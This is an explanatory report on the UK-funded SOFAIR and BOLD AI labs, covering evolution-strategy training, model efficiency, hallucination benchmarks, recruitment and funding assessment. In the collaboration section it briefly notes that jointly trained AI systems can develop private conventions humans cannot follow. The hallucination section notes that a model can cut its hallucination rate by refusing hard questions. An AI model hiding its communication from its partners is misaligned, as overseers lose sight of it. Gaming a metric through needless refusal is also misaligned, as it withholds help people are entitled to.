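The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 words has about a million word pairs to compare, and one of 100,000 words, the length of a novel, has ten billion. A model that writes text compares each word only with earlier ones, which roughly halves these figures. But it repeats the comparisons in every layer, and a large model has dozens of layers.

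Self-attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, but most of the other calculations grow only in proportion to the length, so the squared growth matters mainly for long documents.

The first obstacle to running a model at home is usually memory. The computer has to hold all of the model's parameters, and each one normally takes up two bytes. Developers can compress them to about half a byte each, with some loss of accuracy.

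| Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |

Many home computers have between 8 and 32 GB of memory, which a language model has to share with other programs. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters fits easily, but one the size of the largest Apertus model does not. A transformer also stores information about each earlier word, so it needs more memory as a conversation gets longer.

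People can already run small transformers at home. To improve on them, SOFAIR has to produce models that are more capable than a transformer of the same size, or that handle long texts better.

### What SOFAIR plans to build

The University of Oxford says SOFAIR will rethink architectures (how a model's calculations are laid out), training schemes (how a model learns from data) and distributed systems (which spread the work across several computers). It says SOFAIR will do this instead of building on existing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt.

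SOFAIR's partners have not named the architectures they will try, but researchers elsewhere are working on several alternatives to the transformer. A state-space model, for example, reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If the text doubles in length, the computation only doubles, and the summary needs no extra memory. But the summary may lose a detail from page 3 that the model needs on page 300. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *You Need More Than Attention*, a research project for doctoral students, covers state-space models, recurrent networks (which also carry a summary forward) and hybrid designs.

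Work on distributed systems could help people combine several cheap machines. A lab backed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency is already testing a version of this, according to ARIA (2026). One of its clusters splits a model's layers between older or low-cost GPUs, each passing its output to the next. SOFAIR might be able to use the lab's results, though it will have to show that its own work adds something to them.

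SOFAIR also wants models that reason more reliably, give better explanations of their answers and handle uncertainty better. When a model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several versions of a model and compare their answers. If four versions give four different dates for a battle, the system should report that it has no reliable answer. Probabilistic modelling, David Barber's field, has many subtler methods, but they often need extra computation, which could conflict with the aim of running on cheap hardware.

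The lab will also draw on neuroscience, including how the brain combines different kinds of thinking. The brain is an encouraging example because it runs on roughly 20 watts, much less than a single data-centre GPU. But researchers do not understand it well enough to copy its design, and SOFAIR has not said which findings it will use.

SOFAIR is developing an open-source model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images, to test its ideas. This makes sense because a new component that works well alone may fail inside a complete system. Oxford calls it a "frontier" model, which seems ambitious. Even if SOFAIR gets the 3 million GPU hours offered in the call for the first 18 months, it will have only about half of what the largest Apertus model needed. The test model will probably be much smaller than the leading commercial models, unless SOFAIR's first ideas are remarkably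 efficient.

Mirella Lapata, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, said the lab would also study what data and learning principles AI needs. This overlaps with BOLD's focus on how models learn.

### How backpropagation trains a model

BOLD calls the first of its three research areas "beyond backpropagation". Backpropagation is the method used to train almost all modern neural networks, including transformers.

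Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, 3 and 0.5, and its input is 2. It multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, then 6 by 0.5 to get 3. The correct answer is 5, so the output is too low.

Backpropagation works backwards from this error to find how much each parameter affects the output. Raising the 0.5 by 0.01 would add 0.06 to the output, because the network multiplies that parameter by 6. Raising the 3 by 0.01 would add only 0.01, so the 0.5 gets an adjustment six times as large. One training step might change the parameters to 3.04 and 0.74, which brings the output to about 4.5.

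The calculation needed the intermediate result, 6, from the network's first pass. In a real model, the computer must keep results like this for every layer and every word until it has worked backwards through them. Developers can discard some of these results and recalculate them later, but that takes more computing time.

Training also needs memory for the adjustments and for the running averages that most training methods keep. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results. At that rate, training a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, eight times the memory needed to run it at two bytes per parameter.

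Backpropagation has been hard to replace because a single backward pass shows how to adjust every parameter at once, and it takes only about twice as much computation as running the model forwards.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) lists other drawbacks of backpropagation besides memory. Backpropagation needs calculations that change smoothly, so it cannot easily train a system that includes an ordinary computer program. It also requires chips to exchange large amounts of data, and developers must take special care when storing parameters as very short numbers to save space. The paper's senior authors, Jakob Foerster and Shimon Whiteson, both help lead BOLD.

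### Evolution strategies

The paper's alternative is an evolution strategy, a method that needs only forward passes. The computer makes many slightly altered copies of a model, tests each one, and then changes the original model in the directions that worked best. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, use this formula for each step:

θ′ = θ + (α / N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

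Here θ is the list of current parameters, θ′ is the new list and N is the number of copies. Copy i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the changes. Zᵢ is copy i's score relative to the average, measured in standard deviations. Σ means the sum over all the copies, and α sets the size of the step.

Take a model with two parameters, currently 1 and 2. Suppose its score is 10, minus the square of the first parameter's distance from 3, minus the square of the second's distance from 1. The model therefore scores 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. The evolution strategy uses only the scores, not the rule behind them. With σ set to 0.5, it might test these four copies:

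| Copy | ε | Parameters | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 5.5 | +0.45 |
| B | +1, −1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 7.5 | +1.34 |
| C | −1, +1 | 0.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.34 |
| D | −1, −1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.45 |

Copy B did best, so the model should move towards its changes. Copy C did worst, and because its Z is negative, the formula moves the model away from C's changes. Averaging the four gives +0.89 for the first parameter and −0.45 for the second. If α is 0.5, the new parameters are about 1.45 and 1.78, and the score rises from 5 to about 7.

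The random numbers in this example are neater than real ones. A real model also has billions of parameters, so testing a few copies covers only a tiny fraction of the possible changes.

Dailey and colleagues, mostly at the IT services company Cognizant's AI Lab, found that the method still works surprisingly well. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles and a number game, using only 30 copies at each step. Partway through training, almost every copy did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

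The two-parameter example shows why. Suppose training has brought the parameters to 2.8 and 1.1, for a score of 9.95. The same four changes now produce scores between 9.15 and 9.75, all worse than the original, because they overshoot the best values. But B is still the best copy and C the worst, so the average points in the right direction. A smaller step, with α set to 0.1, raises the score to about 9.98.

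In the real experiments, making the changes smaller produced more copies that beat the original, but training made less progress because noise obscured the small differences between scores. Following only the best of the 30 copies also did worse than averaging them all.

Averaging matters because most of each random change is useless. In a simplified version of the problem, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the useful part of a step has an average length of α, and the useless part a length of about α√(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the useless part is roughly 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Using four times as many copies would halve the useless part. The method presumably still works because most of the useless part barely affects the score.

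### What Foerster and Whiteson's groups found

More copies help, but an ordinary evolution strategy needs a separate random number for every parameter in every copy, and moving those numbers slows a GPU badly.

Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, uses far fewer random numbers than the model has parameters. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million parameters. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other, which gives a change for every parameter in the layer. It therefore has to store only 8,192 numbers per copy of the layer. Thousands of these simple changes can combine into a more complex one.

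The method tested copies of the model at up to 91% of the speed the same hardware could reach when only running the model. For large models with many copies, it was more than 100 times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit whole numbers. They used up to 1,048,576 copies of the model at each step, on a single GPU. The finished model scored 3.40 bits per byte when predicting text (lower is better). A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation, scored 3.58.

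That is impressive for a method many people would have expected to fail, but the comparison has weaknesses. The two models had different designs, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. The transformer was trained with basic backpropagation instead of the improved versions language-model developers normally use. Both scores are also poor by current standards, because large language models usually get below one bit per byte.

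The biggest problem is that the run with a million copies used about 180 times as many GPU hours as the transformer. BOLD, by contrast, hopes that new training methods could need less computing power. The researchers present the method as a way to get more out of limited data when computing power is plentiful, which is the opposite of a typical university's position.

EGGROLL did better at improving existing models. The researchers compared it with GRPO, a widely used training method that relies on backpropagation, on a game in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. With the same hardware and time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. Because EGGROLL used less memory, the GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64.

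They also trained a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, which they could not do with GRPO because their hardware ran out of memory. Accuracy rose from 7% to 33% on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, but only from 11% to 13% on another contest. The training took 32 GPUs for 12 hours, or 384 GPU hours. BOLD's first 3 million GPU hours would cover about 7,800 runs of that size.

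These were recurrent models from the RWKV family, which suit EGGROLL because they leave more memory free for testing copies. On Qwen models, which are transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO. EGGROLL's advantage seems to depend partly on the model's design, so BOLD has a good reason to work with SOFAIR.

Researchers outside BOLD have already improved the method. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved that its shortcut can push a model away from the best solution in an artificial case. But the shortcut adds very little random error, only 0.098% for a layer 4,096 wide. They also found a way to test each change once instead of twice. With equal training time, their version was significantly better in 11 of 14 comparisons and never significantly worse.

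Evolution strategies might also suit BOLD's plan to let more people take part in developing AI. Computers training a 7-billion-parameter model together with backpropagation may have to exchange 14 GB of adjustments at each step. With an evolution strategy, each computer can instead send one score for each copy of the model it tests, because the others can recreate that copy's random changes from a shared starting number. In principle, universities could train a model together over ordinary internet connections, although each would still need a machine that could run the whole model.

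The University of Oxford says BOLD will release its training software, models, test data and benchmarks. The university has not said how much of the lab's effort will go into evolution strategies, and "beyond backpropagation" could include methods quite different from them.

### AI that works with people

BOLD's work on human-centric learning and discovery aims to train AI to collaborate with people. One goal is a "co-scientist" that helps a research team come up with ideas and test them. For example, a biologist might ask why a drug works on only some patients. The system could suggest five explanations and an experiment to distinguish between them, then revise its suggestions based on the results.

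Developers usually reward a model for its own answers. But a good partner needs other skills, such as knowing when to ask a question or explaining an idea clearly enough for a colleague to spot a mistake. BOLD could reward what a person and the model achieve together.

This is difficult because people are slow and expensive to train with. A computer can test a million copies of a small model in seconds, but holding a million conversations with biologists is impractical. Researchers can use simulated people instead, but the AI may learn habits that work only in the simulation. AI systems that train together sometimes develop private conventions that a human partner cannot follow.

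Progress is also hard to measure. A co-scientist that produces 100 plausible ideas may waste a laboratory's time if 99 are wrong. The fairest test would compare teams with and without the system over months, but luck would still affect which team made a discovery. BOLD has not announced how it will judge success. Its co-scientist may take longer to assess than its work on training methods, which researchers can test on a benchmark within a day.

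Jim Naismith, head of Oxford's mathematical, physical and life sciences division, said at the launch that BOLD's ambitious focus was putting "the human in the loop", according to the University of Oxford. That suggests the research on human involvement is more than an addition to the work on algorithms, though the public documents contain much less detail about it than about the algorithms.

### Robots that learn from limited data

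BOLD's embodied learning research covers robots and other physical systems. A language model can learn from billions of pages that people have already written, but a robot often has to collect its own data in real time, and it may break things in the process. If each attempt to pick up a cup takes 30 seconds, a robot can make at most 2,880 attempts a day.

Simulations are faster and safer, but they never match reality exactly. A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a motor may wear out. BOLD wants robots that can adapt to these differences using little data and only the computing power they carry. A rescue robot in a collapsed building, for example, may not have a reliable connection to a data centre.

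Antoine Cully, who leads Imperial's part of BOLD, has worked on this problem for years. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that learned to walk again within about two minutes of being damaged. Before the damage, an evolutionary algorithm had built a large collection of gaits in simulation, so the robot had to test only a few of them to find one that still worked.

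Most of the learning in that experiment happened on a computer beforehand, so the robot itself needed very little data. This approach is harder to apply to a household robot, which would have to handle many situations besides a damaged leg. Ntumba reports that Cully's group also hopes to contribute to engineering, healthcare and scientific discovery.

### Do hallucinations require a new kind of AI?

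In March, the UK government argued that faults such as hallucinations called for new approaches, which could make future systems "far more accurate, transparent and trustworthy" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation*).

A test by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, makes this argument less convincing for hallucinations. The test, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly.

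Rates on this test vary widely, even between leading models.

Suppose two models each fail to answer 30 of 100 questions correctly. A model that guesses on 60% of those 30 gives 18 false answers, while one that guesses on 10% gives three.

As far as outsiders know, the leading models are all based on the transformer. If so, the design alone cannot explain such large differences. Training probably matters a great deal, including whether developers reward a model for admitting ignorance, so developers may be able to reduce false answers without waiting for a new architecture.

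A developer could achieve a low rate without solving the problem, because a model can get one by refusing to answer difficult questions. That would make the model more honest but not more knowledgeable. The rate also does not measure how many questions a model got right. The test covers short factual questions, so a model that does well may still invent a detail when summarising a long report. It does not measure the other faults that ministers named, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning.

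New training methods could still help. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to train a model to give consistent answers to two separate questions, one about a fact and one about its own knowledge. The researchers argue that standard backpropagation cannot calculate adjustments across two separate conversations, whereas an evolution strategy needs only a score for the pair. This method would be a new way to train existing designs, which is closer to BOLD's plans than to SOFAIR's.

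Both labs have a stronger case on cost. Even if transformers never made false statements, a small company might not be able to afford to train one, and a hospital might want a model that runs on its own computers. New designs and training methods could help with both.

### How much of this are companies already doing?

In its call, UKRI asked for research that commercial AI labs were not pursuing. It also put the requirement more loosely, as work that did not duplicate the frontier labs' main interests. Both winners are working on subjects that companies have explored, so whether they meet the requirement depends largely on which version assessors apply.

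Many others besides SOFAIR are looking for cheaper designs. In 2025 the chip maker Nvidia released its Nemotron-H models, which replace most of the transformer's self-attention layers with state-space ones. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, also from 2025, can run on a computer with 16 GB of memory. AI companies have good reason to continue this work because it lowers the cost of running their models.

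A slightly more efficient hybrid from SOFAIR would therefore be hard to distinguish from industry research. SOFAIR has better opportunities in designs that differ much more from the transformer, perhaps by building uncertainty into every calculation or using ideas from neuroscience, because companies are less likely to pursue them. It could also publish its failures, which companies seldom do.

Companies have long worked on evolution strategies, the method BOLD is working on. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used them to train systems to play Atari games, with up to 1,440 copies. That year, OpenAI's blog also published an experiment by Foerster that used an evolution strategy to train a network that relied on rounding errors. More recently, Cognizant has worked on the method, and the EGGROLL paper has a co-author who works at Nvidia.

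Cognizant's research alone might be a problem for BOLD under the strict version of the test, but BOLD is more likely to pass the looser version. Cognizant and Nvidia do not compete with OpenAI or Google to build the most capable general-purpose models, and published research gives little sign that OpenAI or Google is trying to replace backpropagation. They may be doing so in private. But a method that can need 180 times as many GPU hours is unattractive to a company, while a public lab can reasonably spend time finding out whether that number will fall.

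The overlap is greater in BOLD's other two areas. In February 2025, Google introduced AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and ranks them for researchers to test. That June, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs on a robot without an internet connection and can learn some new tasks from a small number of demonstrations.

BOLD could still do something different in these areas. It could study how people and AI learn from each other over a long project, while a company may be more interested in a product that scientists can use straight away. It could also develop methods for robots with much cheaper computers than Google's model needs. BOLD's public plans are not yet detailed enough to show whether it will do either.

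## Setting up the labs and the second funding assessment, July to December 2026

After the June announcement, both labs had to hire staff, find partners and prepare a full proposal for the second research grant, which makes up most of their funding. UKRI planned to assess the labs in autumn 2026. By early December, neither UKRI nor the universities appeared to have announced a result.

### BOLD's launch

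BOLD started by merging five existing research groups. Two are at Oxford (Jakob Foerster's FLAIR and Shimon Whiteson's WhiRL), two are at UCL (DARK and LASP), and one is Antoine Cully's robotics group at Imperial, AIRL. According to the University of Oxford, the merged lab will take on questions too large for a group led by one academic. Its leaders want to work as openly as a university and as quickly as a start-up.

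More than 350 researchers, innovators and policymakers attended the lab's launch festival in Oxford, which the university reported on 2 September. BOLD was still looking for partners and senior staff, so the event was partly a recruitment drive.

Oxford's press release named Iconic, Era4, the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, and the data-centre company Nscale as collaborators, but did not explain what each would contribute. They were not necessarily formal project partners. BOLD could first add formal partners in its proposal for the second grant.

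### Twelve fellows

In its main recruitment effort, BOLD sought up to 12 senior researchers, called BOLD Fellows, across the three universities. The University of Oxford's job advertisement, *BOLD Fellow* (2026), appeared on 20 August and closed on 15 September. It offered a 12-month contract with a salary of £65,336 to £84,663.

The job is big for a one-year contract. Fellows will help manage the lab and shape its scientific direction, run their own research and mentor doctoral students. A student who starts a four-year PhD with a fellow as mentor could lose that mentor before the second year.

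The adverts also differed on how senior a fellow had to be. UCL wanted research achievement "at the very highest international level" and significant experience since the PhD, or an otherwise extraordinary record. The website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, carried a version titled *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford*. This version encouraged applications from people about to finish a PhD as well as academics who already led a group, and invited researchers to spend a sabbatical at BOLD.

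The sabbatical offer makes good sense because a professor on leave has a job to go back to, so a 12-month post carries little risk. The post is much harder to accept for someone who would have to resign from a permanent job and move a family to Britain.

### SOFAIR's first posts

SOFAIR, which has had less publicity, was recruiting at the same time. It offered four-year doctoral places in London with what the University of Oxford called an "enhanced stipend", so the lab seems to have used some of its training grant to pay students more than UKRI's minimum.

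SOFAIR advertised five postdoctoral posts in Edinburgh on 11 August, with a deadline of 7 September. The University of Edinburgh's *Research Associate* (2026) offered £41,064 to £48,822 for 14 months, visa sponsorship and dedicated time on Isambard-AI. In its March call, EPSRC had required funding for at least six research associates across the whole lab, only one more than SOFAIR advertised in Edinburgh.

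The Edinburgh advert also gave more detail about the research than the June announcements had. The new staff will work on models made of separate modules and models that vary how much computation they use depending on the task. They will also study "gradient-free" training, which does not use backpropagation. This is close to BOLD's work on evolution strategies, so the division between a lab for model design and a lab for learning methods is less clear than the funders implied.

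Neither lab appears to have announced who got the advertised jobs.

### What the second assessment covers

In the March call, UKRI set out the stage gate in four steps:

1. About six months after the first grant starts, the lab submits a full proposal for a five-year research grant.
2. A panel of experts interviews the team.
3. EPSRC aims to confirm the result by the start of February 2027.
4. The new grant starts on 1 May 2027.

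The proposal has to cover every aspect of the lab. EPSRC had postponed several subjects until this stage, the largest being partnerships with business, the public sector and charities.

The second assessment was also due to examine responsible research more closely. Bidders had covered it in only 500 words in the first round. Both winners plan to release their work openly, which makes the subject more pressing because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A panel could reasonably ask each lab what it would decline to publish and who would decide.

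Equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI) was the third subject. In its equality impact assessment, UKRI called it "a key part of the stage-gate". Each lab has to identify barriers in its own universities and plan how to reduce them. The first round of hiring gives a panel some early evidence. Short contracts may not help, since they are particularly difficult for people who cannot easily move because they care for children or relatives.

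EPSRC also planned to look again at each lab's structure. It may let the labs buy equipment worth more than £25,000 with the second grant, because its ban on such equipment applied to "this initial grant".

Only an outline of the criteria is public. When UKRI completed the equality assessment, EPSRC was still developing the detailed criteria and intended to use feedback from the first round. It promised to send further details to the winner.

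In June, UKRI added that the assessment would ensure "early progress and robust plans" before it confirmed the remaining money. It did not explain what would count as progress. The panel could hardly expect a new kind of AI model within a few months, so it would probably have to check whether the lab had hired people, signed up partners and started using its computing time. These are reasonable signs of a well-run lab, but weak evidence of whether its main idea is right.

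EPSRC designed this process for one lab, so the call has no rule for comparing two. The £60 million is enough to fund both labs in full, so they do not have to compete for the second grant. A panel that interviewed both teams would still find it hard not to compare them. UKRI has not said publicly whether the same panel will assess both labs, or whether money that one lab fails to win could go to the other.

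### What the late start did to the timetable

The original plan gave the lab six months to get ready. UKRI named the winners almost eight weeks after the planned start date, but still promised an assessment in the autumn.

| Step | Plan in March | Position after the June announcement |
|---|---|---|
| First grants start | 1 May 2026 | No date in the announcement of 23 June |
| Full proposal | About 1 November 2026 | Assessment in autumn 2026 |
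| Result | By the start of February 2027 | No new date |
| Second research grant starts | 1 May 2027 | No new date |
| First research grant ends | 31 October 2027 | Depends on when it started |

If the labs still had to submit their proposals around 1 November, they had a little over four months from the announcement. Six full months would have ended on 23 December, after autumn was over. UKRI may have told the winners before it told the public, which could have given them more time. But the labs seem to have lost some of their preparation time because the funders took longer than planned to choose them.

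Recruitment took up much of the remaining time. Applications for the BOLD fellowships closed 12 weeks after the announcement. The universities then had to choose fellows, who might need to give their current employers up to three months' notice. The fellows are supposed to help set the lab's direction, but most probably could not have arrived in time to do much work on the proposal.

The Edinburgh contracts suggest that SOFAIR's grant started later than 1 May and will also end later. Even a researcher who started the day after the advert closed would have a contract until early November 2027, just after the first research grant was originally due to end. A more realistic start in October or November would take the contract to the end of November or December. Unless the grant ends later too, Edinburgh would have to find other money for the last weeks. An 18-month grant that began on 1 July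 2026, for example, would finish on 31 December 2027.

UKRI seems to have made no public statement on the assessment since June. As of early December 2026, it was not publicly known whether the labs had submitted their proposals or had their interviews. The original plan did not promise a result until February, so the lack of news does not mean that anything has gone wrong. If EPSRC has also moved the second grant's start date, the result could come later than February.

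### Hiring people before the result is known

EPSRC had timed the stage gate to give fixed-term staff at least six months' notice if the funding was about to stop. The original dates put the result at the start of February, nine months before the first grant was due to end. EPSRC could therefore have announced the result as late as the end of April and still given staff six months' notice.

The late start could leave the labs with less time to prepare their proposals, but it may also help their staff by giving them longer to look for other jobs. If the first grant now runs until the end of December 2027 and the result still comes in February, staff will have about 11 months' notice.

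The overlap between the two research grants would also let a successful lab extend staff contracts before they ran out, instead of losing people while waiting for new money.

These protections do less for someone deciding whether to apply than for people who have already taken a job. A candidate for a BOLD fellowship in September was considering a 12-month post at a lab that might lose its research funding. Many universities, especially in the United States, close applications for the next academic year in December or January, so a cautious fellow might start applying elsewhere within weeks of arriving, before EPSRC had announced its decision.

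The contracts are shorter than the grant. BOLD said in its advert that it was exploring extensions. The three universities could, for example, guarantee each fellow 18 months' work whatever happened at the stage gate. An extra six months for all 12 fellows would cost about £390,000 to £510,000 in salaries, plus pensions and other employment costs. The first grant might cover some of that, which would reduce the universities' risk. This seems a fair price for making the jobs more attractive, and EPSRC had asked universities to be creative about recruitment.

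Doctoral students are the most secure because they have a separate grant. A new student at SOFAIR has four years of funding, while a new postdoctoral researcher in Edinburgh has 14 months.

### Pay

BOLD pays well by the standards of British universities. Its lowest salary for a fellow is about a third higher than the highest SOFAIR offered in Edinburgh, although the Edinburgh posts are more junior. Salaries for all 12 fellows would total between £784,000 and just over £1 million a year.

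BOLD's offer compares less well with jobs in industry. BOLD said it wanted, among others, researchers who had finished a PhD a couple of years earlier and were doing well at a frontier lab. The largest AI companies often pay such people several times what BOLD offers, and may add shares. Someone leaving for BOLD would probably also give up a permanent job.

BOLD hopes to make up for some of this by letting fellows choose their own research and publish it, which is harder at companies that keep their best results private. That freedom may be enough for a few people who already have savings or are frustrated with their employer. The lab needs only 12 fellows, so it does not have to match the companies' pay for everyone.

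Companies could also top up salaries, as EPSRC had suggested. This would narrow the pay gap, but a fellow paid partly by a chip maker might find it awkward to spend the year on an idea that made its chips less useful.

### The search for 5,000 processors

BOLD is also trying to get far more computing power than the government has promised. In the fellowship advert, the University of Oxford said the lab was "working hard" to reach the equivalent of 5,000 Nvidia H100s, which are GPUs designed for data centres, with support from industry and government.

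BOLD wants a system nearly as powerful as the whole of Isambard-AI. The only computing time confirmed so far is 3 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over 18 months, less than 5% of what 5,000 H100s could supply in that time.

By early December, it had not announced reaching the target. ELLIS described the lab as "scaling toward" the target, and at the launch Foerster spoke of "unprecedented computing resources", but neither said how much the companies had agreed to provide.

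BOLD could not pay for this itself. Running 5,000 GPUs for a year takes 43.8 million GPU hours, which would cost about €88 million (roughly £75 million) at the €2 an hour used earlier to value the government's offer. That is more than both labs can receive from the government over six years. BOLD's whole second grant of up to £22 million would last less than four months. The lab needs companies to lend it machines or give it time on them, or the government to increase its share.

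BOLD's request for so many chips can be consistent with its aim of making AI depend less on huge data centres, because researchers may have to test thousands of ideas to find one efficient method. But if BOLD's best results needed 5,000 GPUs to reproduce, few other universities could check them.

Relying on companies could also limit the "independent research agenda" that EPSRC required, even if the companies do not choose the lab's projects. Researchers tend to try ideas that run well on the machines they have, so a design that suits another kind of chip might never get a proper test. A chip maker also has more reason to favour methods that need a lot of its chips. Evolution strategies, which use a lot of computation, could be one of these.

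Company support could still be reasonable. Cheaper AI might lead people to use more of it, so chip makers could also gain from efficient methods. Nvidia and AMD are competitors, and having both as collaborators could make BOLD less dependent on either, though the lab would need to do extra engineering work to make its software run well on both companies' chips.

A company that lends machines for one year can end a six-year research programme early by not renewing the loan. It might also want to see results first or delay their publication. BOLD could protect itself by refusing such terms and publishing the main points of each agreement, but it does not appear to have done so yet. The stage gate makes it harder to turn down an offer, because the lab needs to show EPSRC some industrial support by the autumn.

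SOFAIR has less of this problem. It will train its models on Isambard-AI, but it wants them to run on several cheap machines with little memory. Each costs much less than £25,000, so the lab can buy its own under the first grant's rules.
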